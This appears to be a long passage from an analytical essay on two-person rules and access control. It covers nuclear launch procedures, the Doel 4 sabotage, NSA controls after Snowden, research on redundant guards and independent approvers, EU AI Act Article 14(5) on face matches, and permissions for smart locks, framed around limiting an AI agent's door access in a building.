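These features also back each other up. If one officer forgets to close a padlock, the distance between the switches still stops the other officer from launching alone. But none of the features ensures that the order is a good one. The crew check only that it is genuine, and no second person can veto a US president who decides to launch. Similarly, an approver in a building who confirms only that an unlock request came from the landlord's AI agent hasn't judged whether the plumber should go in.

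The Air Force's newer consoles work faster but still need two people, according to the museum's *Boeing LGM-30G Minuteman III*. Air Force Global Strike Command says the crew must turn a key and three switches simultaneously, which one person presumably could not do alone.

Placing two controls twelve feet apart stops one person from operating both at once because a person can't reach that far. Distance wouldn't stop an AI agent with two accounts in a door system, which could send both commands within the same second. Software needs to prevent any single account from giving both approvals and any single administrator from creating the second account.

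### Acting together, approving and being present

People use the name "two-person rule" for three arrangements that give quite different protection. With joint action, such as turning the launch keys, nothing happens unless both officers act. With approval, one person does the whole job after someone else has agreed to it. With presence, the second person only has to be there. The US military calls an area with this last requirement a no-lone zone, and the people in it must keep each other in sight.

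When a task takes two people to carry out, neither can physically do it alone. Having a second person present only makes it likely that somebody will notice something wrong, and it fails if that person looks away or doesn't understand what the first is doing. Air Force policy therefore requires each person to know the task well enough to spot the other doing it wrong. A receptionist standing beside an electrician would satisfy a rule that only required a second person to be present, but would probably not notice the electrician disconnecting a camera.

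Approval is the easiest of these to build into software because the approver can be anywhere, but it also gives the approver the least information. Someone approving a request on a phone sees only the request and can't watch what the electrician does, as a person in the room could. Presence is the hardest to apply to an AI agent, because a person can't watch an agent that handles hundreds of requests a minute, and embarrassment won't make the agent behave better.

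### The sabotage at Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, somebody at the Doel nuclear power station in northern Belgium manually opened a valve designed to drain lubricating oil quickly from the Doel 4 reactor's steam turbine in case of fire. There was no fire, and nobody had ordered the valve opened, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* reports that about 65,000 litres drained away in 37 minutes and that repairs cost an estimated 30 million euros. The turbine stood in a non-nuclear part of the plant, and the reactor shut down automatically.

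Within a week of the shutdown at Doel 4, Belgium's nuclear regulators thought a worker had probably caused it on purpose, according to World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014). Investigators considered terrorism, but their seven-year inquiry ended without an answer. The reactor restarted on 19 December 2014, after 600 people had worked on the analysis and repairs, according to *Doel 4*, a statement by the plant's operator, Electrabel.

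Electrabel says it has since taken additional safety measures, including a change to its cameras. The Brussels Times reported in *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations* that the regulator planned to impose stricter measures at every Belgian nuclear power station. These measures may well have included a two-person rule, but the evidence for one is weaker than in the American case below. The rule's effect would be hard to detect anyway, because sabotage of this kind is so rare that a few years without an incident would prove little.

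The form of the rule also matters. A joint-action rule requiring two keys for the valve would have stopped a lone saboteur, but it could also have delayed a lone worker trying to drain the oil during a fire. A ban on entering the turbine hall alone would have avoided most of that delay, because either of the two people inside could still have opened the valve in an emergency. It would also have given investigators a witness. The same reasoning favours letting one worker quickly shut off the water when a pipe bursts in an apartment, but not letting that worker enter unobserved.

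### What the NSA adopted after Snowden

Edward Snowden was a contractor who worked as a system administrator for the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. System administrators run the agency's computer networks, so they can reach files they have no reason to read. In June 2013, after Snowden's disclosures to the press, General Keith Alexander, then the agency's director, told Congress that about 1,000 administrators had that level of authority in certain areas. The Washington Times (2013) reported that most were contractors.

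Alexander announced a "two-man rule" the following month, but press accounts differ on what it required. According to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013), two administrators had to work simultaneously to access key information, which would be joint action. According to a report quoted in security writer Bruce Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, an administrator could move such information only "with another administrator present". Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) describes the general idea as approval by another employee. If the second administrator only had to be present, the first could have copied files while the second mistook the copying for routine maintenance.

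According to the report Schneier quotes, the NSA had also locked its server rooms and required two people to enter them. Alexander expected the whole change to take time, with about 15,000 sites to fix.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's audit *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) is the best evidence of what followed. According to the audit, a contractor had taken about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013, and the NSA responded with 40 security initiatives. By June 2015 it had told Congress that 34 were complete. The auditors examined seven of the 40 at four sites and found that the NSA had carried out two effectively, made partial progress on two and failed to carry out three effectively.

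Two-person access to data centres was one of the partial successes. At three of the four sites, the Department of Defense Inspector General found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment inside the rooms, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. Even if two people had to enter together, either could reach a machine while the other wasn't paying attention. A landlord could make a similar mistake by requiring two approvals to open a building's front door but leaving the apartment keys in the lobby.

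The NSA disputed the tone of the audit more than its findings. A senior official had told the auditors that the agency was "more concerned with taking an action than assessing specific risks". The agency asked the auditors to say instead that it had acted tactically because of the urgency. It also called its overall progress "a good news story".

In 2018 the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency still had not properly implemented two-person access for its data centres and equipment rooms. Defense One (2019) reported the same finding a year later, and so did Burgess (2022), in *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues*. The near-identical wording suggests that the inspector general was repeating one unfinished recommendation, so the agency may have made progress between reports. But nearly nine years after the announcement, the work was apparently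 still unfinished. The audits assessed whether the controls were in place, but not whether they had prevented any leaks.

Cost may be part of the explanation. Two-person control can double personnel costs, as Schneier points out in *Protecting Against Leakers*, so it is better to reduce the number of people who need to be trusted. Alexander planned to cut the number of system administrators by 90 percent, but the 2016 audit found that the number of people with privileged access kept rising after the NSA reset its list. A landlord deciding what an AI agent may do has the same choice, and removing a permission the agent doesn't need costs much less than paying somebody to approve each use.

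### How added guards can reduce security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, all of which also apply to adding a second approver.

An extra guard may introduce a new cause of failure that affects everyone. Institutional Investor's *Fail-Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* retells Sagan's comparison with an aircraft. More engines make it less likely that all of them will stop, but each one could also explode and bring down the plane. Similarly, each new guard could be an infiltrator.

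Two of Indira Gandhi's guards assassinated her together in 1984, while she was India's prime minister. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes how officials had sent extra security personnel to her residence after a series of death threats. One of the two assassins was among those added. The officer in charge had reorganised security to stop an attack from outside. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

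Sagan's second reason is that people make less effort when they think somebody else is checking, which researchers call social shirking. In 2009, a US Army major, Nidal Hasan, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. Counterterrorism offices in San Diego and Washington had already known of messages between him and a suspected terrorist. According to Bunn and Sagan, each office thought the other was monitoring the messages, and neither was.

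Something similar happened in 2012 at Y-12, a US site that stores weapons-grade uranium. An 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences and set off several alarms. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently tired of checking them. Armed guards inside the building heard hammering before dawn and assumed it was construction work. Several layers of security failed for much the same reason: each group of guards found it easy to believe nothing was wrong.

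Finally, people who feel safer may take greater risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation. For example, a landlord who would never let an AI agent open apartments on its own might connect it to every door in the building once a night clerk has to approve each request. If the clerk then approves everything, the building is less secure than it was before the landlord added the check.

### How much harm the extra guards do

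Matthew Bunn, who later wrote the worst-practices guide with Sagan, accepted that guards affect one another but questioned Sagan's numbers. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it reaches zero with six guards. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Bunn found it more plausible that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a fixed percentage of what is left. The table shows the chance of stopping an attack under both assumptions, if one successful guard is enough.

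| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard reduces effectiveness by 15 percent | Each new guard reduces effectiveness by 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even under Sagan's assumption, the most pessimistic of these, a second guard raises the chance of success from 75 to 84 percent, but a third starts to lower it. The illustration is therefore a fairly weak argument against having two approvers and a much stronger one against adding a third and a fourth after every incident.

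Bunn also described ways in which having more people helps. A small team may not have enough people to run a two-person rule, while a larger one can make sure that nobody is ever alone at a critical point. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. A traitor who would be disastrous on a team of five guards may make little difference on a team of 20. Staffing is also an obstacle for landlords. An apartment complex with one on-call worker at night can't ask a second employee to approve an entry unless it pays somebody else to be awake.

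Bunn noted that no public data showed how strong the effects Sagan described were at a real site. He suggested collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already had to stage. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, was more dismissive. He found the kind of redundancy Sagan discussed of little relevance to nuclear security and recommended a risk-informed approach.

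Later modeling work partly supports Sagan. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. *Redundancy and Reliability* presents a mathematical model of a team in which each new member leads the others to make less effort, so the system can become less reliable. These models show that the effect is possible, but a landlord can't use them to predict how carefully a particular clerk will read the fortieth request of the night.

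### When both people fail together

In 2004, thieves stole about £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The vault opened only if two managers worked together, so the thieves took both managers' families hostage and forced the managers to help, according to Bunn and Sagan. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. The two-person rule failed even though both managers may have been honest.

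A person and an AI agent are less likely to fail together, because a threat to the person doesn't affect the agent, and hidden instructions in an email that fool the agent may not fool the person. Using two different AI models should help for the same reason, if their mistakes differ.

Two people can also conspire. Conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. If 10 percent is typical, a two-person rule addresses most insider crime, but it may make conspiracies a larger share of what remains, since a criminal who can't act alone has a reason to recruit. Minuteman's vote from outside the capsule is a sensible safeguard because two officers on the same shift would also have to persuade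 people elsewhere.

People also ignore rules that seem pointless. The NZ Herald reports that some launch officers at times left open the blast door that protected their capsule, as fear of a Soviet attack faded. At a Russian institute that Bunn visited, staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday because work next door kept setting it off, so any employee could have planned a theft for that day.

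Bunn and Sagan therefore advise organisations to find and remove unnecessary security rules. They quote one estimate that at least 30 percent of the rules in any large organisation are useless or harmful. The figure sounds like a guess, but the advice is good. If a landlord requires a second approval to change a lightbulb in the lobby, staff will learn to click "approve" without reading, and will probably do the same with a request for access to somebody's bedroom.

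### The arithmetic of independent checks

Suppose two approvers each miss one bad request in ten. If they judge independently, both miss the same bad request one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so adding the second approver cuts the number of bad requests that get through by a factor of ten.

Now suppose that the second approver follows the first half the time and judges independently the other half. The first still misses one bad request in ten. When the first misses one, the second also misses it every time they follow and one time in ten when they judge independently. The probability that both miss a bad request is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055, or about one in 18. The landlord still pays for two approvers, but the second reduces the number of missed bad requests by less than half.

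If each reviewer misses a share m of bad requests, and the second copies the first's decision a share f of the time and otherwise judges independently, the combined miss rate is m × (f + (1 − f) × m). When m is 0.1, this rate changes with f as follows.

| How often the second follows the first | Bad requests that both miss |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 in 100 |
| One time in ten | 1 in 53 |
| A quarter of the time | 1 in 31 |
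| Half the time | 1 in 18 |
| Always | 1 in 10 |

If the second approver follows the first even one time in ten, nearly twice as many bad requests get through. By the same formula, a landlord's money is better spent on making the second approver more independent than on training them to miss less. If training meant the second approver never missed anything when they looked, but they still followed half the time, both approvers would miss one bad request in 20, barely better than one in 18 without the training. If the untrained approver followed only a quarter of the time, both would miss one in 31. It is therefore worth hiding the first approver's decision until the second has made their own, and showing the second different evidence. The EU AI Act's rule that two people must confirm certain face matches also depends on those people deciding independently.

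Shared mistakes raise the miss rate even if the second approver doesn't copy anyone. If the approvers are two instances of one AI model, f can also stand for the mistakes they share.

A second approver also increases the number of good requests refused. If each approver wrongly refuses one good request in 50 and either can block it, two independent approvers refuse about one in 25. Some of those will be urgent, such as requests from tenants with water coming through the ceiling.

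These figures describe only honest mistakes on ordinary requests. An attacker can choose a moment when both approvers are tired or write a request that will mislead both, and two approvers who conspire can approve anything. The one-in-ten rate is also invented for the example. A landlord could estimate the real rates by sending the approvers harmless test requests they should refuse, but only if the approvers don't know which requests are tests. At Y-12, years before the nun's break-in, managers of the guard company told their guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings a mock attack would target, and the guards scored "outstanding".

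## Two people to confirm a face match: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, contains a two-person rule. Under Article 14(5), an organisation that uses certain systems to identify people from their faces or bodies may not act on a match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. They must also be "natural persons", so an AI agent can't be either of them.

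Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the rule by the "significant consequences" of an incorrect match for the person concerned. Article 14(5) is mainly there to catch a machine's mistake, whereas the launch keys in a missile capsule mainly stop one officer from acting alone.

### Which systems the rule covers

The rule applies to "remote biometric identification". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set three conditions. The system must be intended to establish who somebody is, work without that person's active involvement, and compare their biometric data with a reference database. Biometric data can come from a face, a voice or a way of walking. The draft guidelines and the Commission's *Biometrics*, a web page of examples, show which of these uses count as remote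 biometric identification and which do not.

| Use | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a burglary suspect from a private security camera | Yes | The suspect took no part |
| Comparing faces from a stadium's ceiling cameras with a database after an incident | Yes | The visitors took no part |
| Opening a front door for residents who registered their faces | No | Residents agreed to register and step up to the scanner |
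| Turning banned fans away at a stadium gate | No | Fans have to step in front of the camera |
| Following somebody by their red scarf | No | Clothing is not biometric data |

A landlord would therefore need two people to confirm that a corridor camera had spotted a banned former tenant, but nobody to check the face scanner at the front door. The Commission reasons that scanners people knowingly use have a minor effect on their rights compared with cameras that can identify a crowd. That makes sense as a limit on surveillance but less sense as protection against errors, since someone wrongly turned away by a scanner is also harmed by an incorrect match.

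### What "separately" demands

Article 14(5) doesn't define "separately". It most naturally means that each person makes their own check, so two colleagues glancing at one screen and agreeing would not be enough. But the article doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer or to look at different evidence. According to the recital, both people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator.

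So the first checker could be the operator who ran the search and already believes the result, and the second could be a colleague at the next desk who has just heard the operator say the match is certain. The second check would then be worth much less, as with two approvers of door requests. Hiding the operator's answer from the colleague would better fit the Act's word "separately".

The system's supplier can build the check into the software or specify it as a procedure for the customer to carry out. A built-in check, which withholds a match until two accounts have confirmed it, is much stronger than a procedure, for the same reason that NIST wants separated duties built into access permissions.

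The two-person requirement doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police are therefore not automatically exempt. But a police error can put an innocent person in jail, so the exception could remove the second checker where mistakes do the most harm.

### When the duty starts

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed it to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards that suppliers need were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of them, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. The Commission's updated text marks no change to the wording of Article 14.

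The duty does not apply to systems already on the market before the new date unless their design changes significantly. This exemption covers every unit of a model, including units sold later. If a supplier lawfully sells the first unit of a face-search system in November 2027, a shop could buy another unit of the same design in 2029 and still not need two people to confirm a match. For systems intended for public authorities, suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

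### How well people check a match

Automation bias is the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. Article 14 requires suppliers to help the people overseeing a system stay aware of this bias, but awareness may not be enough. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), people compared pairs of faces already labelled on screen as the same person or different people. Most labels were right, but when one was wrong, accuracy fell in all three experiments. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022) found that masks made reviewers less accurate and more easily swayed by the software, but no less confident. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they did the checking themselves.

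Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, ran an experiment closer to a real search. They showed 149 American adults a surveillance image of a robber beside three faces that software had supposedly suggested. All three faces belonged to presumably innocent people, and participants could answer "none of them". Each face had a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84, which the researchers had assigned at random.

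Participants rated the face with the top score as most like the robber, giving it 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest score. But the scores didn't change whom they accused, and each of the three faces received about a third of the accusations. More worryingly, 74 percent of participants accused somebody. In a second task, random biographical notes replaced the scores, and 57 percent accused somebody. About half of those chose the man described as having committed similar crimes before, roughly twice as many as chose either of the others.

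The participants were untrained, the real culprit was never among the faces, and only 14 percent passed the attention check the researchers had planned to use, so these error rates shouldn't be applied directly to a security office. But professionals are not reliably better. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on a system that screens passport applications. When they looked for an adult's face among the software's suggestions, they were wrong more than half the time, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students.

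These experiments tested reviewers one at a time, so they don't measure what a second person adds. If two people like those in the first task chose from the same three faces without conferring, they would both accuse the same innocent man roughly 18 to 55 percent of the time. The figure would be lowest if choices were spread evenly over the three faces and highest if everyone who accused somebody picked the same face. A second reviewer would help considerably, but only if they saw all the candidates, because one who saw only the first reviewer's choice could not expose the error by choosing somebody else.

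Requiring two reviewers to agree would remove many errors, but if both saw the same misleading note, the remaining errors would be more concentrated on one person. In the second task, about 51 percent of the accusations were against the man with the supposed record. If two reviewers saw the same notes but chose independently, and the faces were otherwise equally convincing, about 69 percent of the accusations they agreed on would be against him. Stewart and Kukucka recommend withholding such information and having a qualified colleague verify each judgement without knowing the first person's decision.

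People can also trust software too little. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave Londoners 160 pairs of faces, of which 16 showed two different people. In the first two experiments, 54 and 56 participants judged each pair alone and then again with the answer from a real face recognition system. The researchers told them that the system had been over 99.9 percent accurate on similar tests. It made no mistakes on these pairs, so copying its answers would have given a perfect score, but no participant got one.

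Mueller and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which people missed nearly half of the mismatches when a tenth of the pairs were mismatched, but only a quarter when half of the pairs were. When most matches sent to a reviewer are correct, better software could therefore make the reviewer worse at catching the remaining errors. The researchers also report that people and software tend to struggle with the same pairs of faces, so a reviewer's errors are not fully independent of the software's.

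Article 14(5) sensibly requires competence and training, but an employer should test for competence rather than assume that training provides it. Stewart and Kukucka report that the benefits of training are small and inconsistent. Mueller and colleagues report that specialist facial examiners do perform well, so an employer could choose its two checkers by their scores on a face-matching test.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

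In 2018, a security camera at a Shinola watch store filmed a man suspected of shoplifting. Face recognition software wrongly flagged Robert Williams's driver's licence photo as a likely match, and Detroit police arrested him. In June 2024, the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change how its police use the technology, The Gander (2024) reports. At the time of the arrest, the city had no policy on police use of face recognition and had not trained officers in its dangers, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the American Civil Liberties Union's account of the lawsuit.

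According to the ACLU of Michigan, the settlement bans arrests based only on a face recognition result, or on a photo lineup that directly follows one. This suggests that police had been accepting such lineups as confirmation. In a lineup, a witness tries to pick the suspect from a set of pictures. But the software selected its candidate because he looked like the man on the video, so a witness looking for a resemblance will tend to pick him too, and the lineup adds little independent evidence.

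Police must now have independent and reliable evidence linking a person to the crime, such as a fingerprint or a record of where the person was that day, before making an arrest or even holding a lineup. In a statement quoted in FOX 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement*, the police department says it has also introduced three independent sign-offs before investigators may use a match, and treats a match only as a tip.

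The requirement for other evidence is probably a stronger safeguard than the three signatures. Article 14(5) is weaker on this point because both people checking the match may look at the same two pictures. Two careful people might have noticed that Williams was not the man in the video, but the resemblance that caused the software's false match might also have misled them. A European police force could also be exempt from the rule.

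Detroit's settlement also involves outsiders. Police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when they used face recognition as evidence, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). A defence lawyer has a strong reason to look for a mistake, which a second officer in the same unit may lack. Insurance Journal's *Detroit Agrees to $300K Settlement in Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation Case* (2024) reports that police must also review cases from 2017 to 2023 and notify a prosecutor if they find an arrest made without independent evidence.

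### What the article separates

Article 14(5) separates the machine's finding from the decision to act on it. An AI agent watching a lobby could tell a guard that a face resembled one on the building's list of banned visitors, but it could not lock the inner door in response until two people had confirmed the match.

The two-person rule still allows one employee to decide whose face goes into the database, run the search, serve as one of the two checkers and choose how to respond to the result. The second checker confirms only the person's identity, and nobody else has to agree that the response is justified. A correctly identified person may have a good reason to be there, such as a former tenant visiting his daughter.

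The rule also does little to stop people from misusing correct matches. When Verkada's sales director used face search to find pictures of female colleagues, others in the private chat channel could have confirmed that every match was correct. Preventing that kind of misuse takes a second party who checks the reason for a search before it happens, and Article 14(5) doesn't require one.

### Cost and delay

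A second checker costs money. If a shop's cameras flag 200 faces a day and each check takes a minute, the second person adds more than three hours of work a day. The recital says the requirement should not pose an "unnecessary burden", and it allows the two people to come from different organisations. An apartment building with one guard at night could use an employee of a remote monitoring company as the second checker.

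Delay is a more serious problem, because a suspect can walk out while the second person is still finding the picture. But the rule restricts only actions based on the identification. A guard who sees somebody forcing a door can intervene at once without knowing who it is. Guards have to wait only when the match is their sole reason to act, which is also when a mistaken match would make them act against somebody who had done nothing suspicious.

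As with door requests, adding a second checker means losing more correct matches. If each checker independently confirms 80 percent of them, both confirm only 64 percent. Both checks could also get worse if, as Sagan warns, people make less effort when someone else is checking. A shop about to throw a customer out can reasonably accept losing about a third of correct matches to avoid accusing more innocent people. That loss is harder to justify in a hospital that uses its cameras to look for a confused patient who has wandered off, where a wrong match only sends a nurse to the wrong corridor. Read literally, Article 14(5) requires two confirmations in both cases.

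## Permissions for locks and devices in smart homes

A shop can pay a second person to confirm a face match, but most homes have no one available for such checks. Makers of smart locks and cameras rely mainly on permissions instead, which limit what one person or app can do alone. Researchers have measured how well these permissions fit their intended tasks and have asked people what permissions they would want.

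### Apps that could lock and unlock

Samsung's SmartThings platform connects lights, locks, alarms and other devices in a home. In *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications*, Fernandes, Jung and Prakash (2016) analysed 499 of the 521 apps offered in the SmartThings store in 2015 to find out how many broke the principle of least privilege. They counted an app as over-privileged if its permissions allowed it to do anything that its code did not actually do.

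Samsung's documentation listed 66 commands that the permissions allowed, but the researchers found 93 by creating a dummy device for each of the platform's 64 permissions and querying the platform for what each device could do. They then wrote a program to analyze the apps' code, manually checked 33 apps that it might have analyzed incorrectly, and found that it had wrongly flagged 24.

At least 276 of the 499 apps, or 55 percent, could do more than they needed to. If that count still includes the 24 false alarms, the true figure is about half.

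This happened because SmartThings granted permissions in bundles. One app, auto-lock, only needed to lock a door, but the permission for locking also covered unlocking. Unlocking is much riskier, because a mistake could let in a burglar rather than shut a family out for an evening. Fernandes and colleagues make the same point about ovens, since turning one on at the wrong time could start a fire rather than spoil dinner, as turning one off would.

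A second flaw made the bundles bigger. Once an owner let an app use a device for one purpose, the app could use it for everything. An app that requested access only to check a lock's battery could also open the door and set new entry codes. In this way, at least 213 apps, or 43 percent, gained permissions they had no use for. Their developers couldn't have avoided this. Owners had little chance of noticing it because the installation screen listed devices but not the permissions the app had requested.

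Fernandes and colleagues also showed 22 SmartThings owners a battery-checking app. Twenty would have let it monitor their door lock, but only three realised that it could send the door's codes to an outside server. The sample is small, but the participants were enthusiasts with an average of 15 apps installed, so other owners probably understood less.

An earlier study of Android phones found that about a third of 940 apps had more permissions than they needed, and attributed much of this over-privilege to developer confusion. On SmartThings, the platform's design caused most of the over-privilege, so better training for developers would not have fixed it. A landlord who connects an AI agent to a lock system has a similar problem if even the system's narrowest permission grants more access than the agent needs.

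An over-privileged app does not necessarily cause harm. Sixty-eight of the apps used permissions they had never asked for, but the study's examples are harmless, such as a wake-up app that changed the colour of the bedroom lights. The researchers worried that Samsung would find the flaw harder to fix as more apps came to depend on it. An agent's broad access could likewise become harder to restrict if a building's staff get used to it during a trial.

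As a remedy, they suggested grouping commands by risk, so that an app could have the safe ones without the dangerous ones. They admitted that this is difficult. Somebody has to rate each command for each kind of device, because switching off a lightbulb is harmless but switching off a burglar alarm isn't. Finer permissions also give owners more to configure, and many people won't bother.

### SmartThings since the study

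The apps that Fernandes and colleagues studied no longer run. Samsung told developers in *The New Era of Edge and Matter* (2022) that it would remove them starting on 30 September 2022. It later gave owners until 31 December, according to SmartThings. Samsung moved many automations from its servers to the hub in the owner's home and encouraged people to rebuild their old apps as routines. The 55 percent figure therefore shouldn't be quoted as a measurement of SmartThings today.

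SmartThings still bundles some device permissions. Its current developer guide, *API Access App Setup*, lists separate permissions that an outside app can request to read a device's state, to rename or delete the device, and to send it commands. An owner can limit the command permission to a single device, but nothing on the list separates locking from unlocking. A family that connected an AI agent to lock up at night would also be allowing it to unlock the door, unless the software between the agent and SmartThings left out the unlock command.

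SmartThings can define narrower permissions. One on the same list only lets an app read whether the home's security system is armed.

SmartThings has also shortened the life of personal access tokens, which are strings of characters that let software use an owner's account with whatever permissions the owner selects. According to SmartThings' *Authorization and Permissions*, a token now expires after 24 hours. Tokens created before 30 December 2024 could last up to 50 years. SmartThings recommends a different login method for software that needs continuing access, so the 24-hour limit doesn't apply to every connected agent.

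### What 425 people would allow

We can call a permission excessive only if we have some idea of what the right permission would be. *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla et al., 2018) reports a survey that asked 425 American adults what they would let different people do in a home full of connected devices.

Each participant considered one of 22 actions, such as turning on the lights or watching live video. They said whether a spouse, a 16-year-old child, an 8-year-old child, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour should each be able to do it always, sometimes or never. Participants explained their answers and, if they had chosen "always" or "never", rated how inconvenient it would be if the system got it wrong.

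Respondents' answers depended on the action and the relationship, and varied widely for a single device. Averaged over the six relationships, 33 percent would never let the other person play music through a voice assistant, but 60 percent would never let them use it to shop online. Across all the actions, 94 percent would always give a spouse access, compared with 10 percent for a babysitter and under 1 percent for a neighbour. Yet many products at the time granted access to a whole device, and one popular smart lock had only two kinds of user, guest and owner.

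A lock shows why that is too crude.

| Action | What participants would allow |
|---|---|
| Seeing whether the door is locked | Significantly more than deleting the log, for teenagers, relatives and babysitters |
| Answering the door, which includes unlocking it from a phone | 26 percent would never allow it, leaving aside young children |
| Adding a user to the home's system, or other administrative tasks | 90 percent would always let a spouse, 40 percent a teenager and under 20 percent anyone else |
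| Deleting the lock's log | 77 percent would never allow it |

The 425 participants were divided among 22 actions, so only about 19 people judged each one, and a single person's answer can shift a result by about five percentage points. The gap between answering the door and deleting the log is far too big for shifts of that size to explain.

Even for a spouse, only 68 percent of participants would always allow deletion of the log, and one wrote, "No one should be able to delete the security logs." That view is close to NIST's advice to keep control over access separate from control over the audit log, though the participants were members of the public who had probably never heard of that advice. Their objection seems to have been based more on principle than on fear. Of the five people who would never let a spouse delete the log, four said it would be no inconvenience if the system allowed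 it by mistake.

Permission to open the door depended much more on circumstances. Two-thirds of participants would sometimes let a babysitter answer it, often because the parents would be out when a delivery came. He et al. nevertheless suggest a default that never lets visitors such as babysitters use locks, doors or cameras. Owners could change the default, but if a family forgot to, the babysitter could not use a phone to let in a delivery.

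Participants also disagreed about how the same circumstance should affect permissions. About 44 percent said that it might matter who else was at home. Some would allow another person to do more when they were there to supervise. Others would allow less, because the person could ask them to do it instead. A company can't accommodate both preferences with a single default rule, and it would be risky to let an AI agent guess which kind of household it was in.

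People were bothered both when the system wrongly gave permission and when it wrongly refused it. Among those who would never let a neighbour write rules for when the lock opens, 93 percent called it a major inconvenience if the system allowed this. Among those who would always let somebody see whether the door was locked, 64 percent said the same about a wrongful refusal, partly because they feared being locked out. A landlord who adds checks to a door system should therefore expect complaints about refusals too.

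The survey has limits as a guide for AI agents. Participants were imagining situations, and some owned no connected devices. The six relationships it covered did not include repair workers, landlords or software. The babysitter is the closest match to a plumber, because the owner trusts both with a particular job at particular hours. An agent is harder to match to any of the six because it acts for whoever instructs it. Participants trusted spouses out of respect for an equal marriage and teenagers because they seemed mature, and neither reason applies to an agent.

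### How Matter grants access

Matter is a standard that lets locks, lights and other devices from different makers work with the home systems of Google, Amazon, Apple and Samsung. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group, publishes it. The latest version, 1.6, came out in June 2026, according to the Matter Handbook.

Every Matter device has an access control list. The Matter SDK's *Access Control Guide* explains that each entry names a party, the parts of the device that party may use and one of four privilege levels. The table shows the levels, with examples from the standard's door-lock functions as first published in 2022.

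| Level | What it generally allows | Example on a lock |
|---|---|---|
| View | Reading the device's state | Seeing whether the door is locked |
| Operate | Sending ordinary commands | Locking or unlocking the door |
| Manage | Changing the device's settings | Changing how soon the door relocks itself |
| Administer | Changing the access control list | Adding a user or a PIN code |

Matter would have prevented the battery problem at SmartThings, because an app with the View privilege can read a lock's state but can't open it. Matter also separates permission to open the door from permission to add users, much as the people in He and colleagues' survey wanted. An AI agent with the Operate privilege could let a plumber in but couldn't create a code for the plumber to use again next week.

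However, locking and unlocking still share a level. An entry can restrict an agent to certain functions of a device, but not to only one of these two commands. The auto-lock app would therefore still have the problem that the SmartThings study described ten years earlier.

Each level also includes the ones below it. A party that can add PIN codes can also unlock the door, so an owner can't use Matter's levels to let an agent manage codes without also letting it open doors. This overlap is less serious than it might seem, since an agent that can create a code can get somebody through the door anyway. But because the levels are cumulative, Administer combines the powers a careful building owner would most want to divide.

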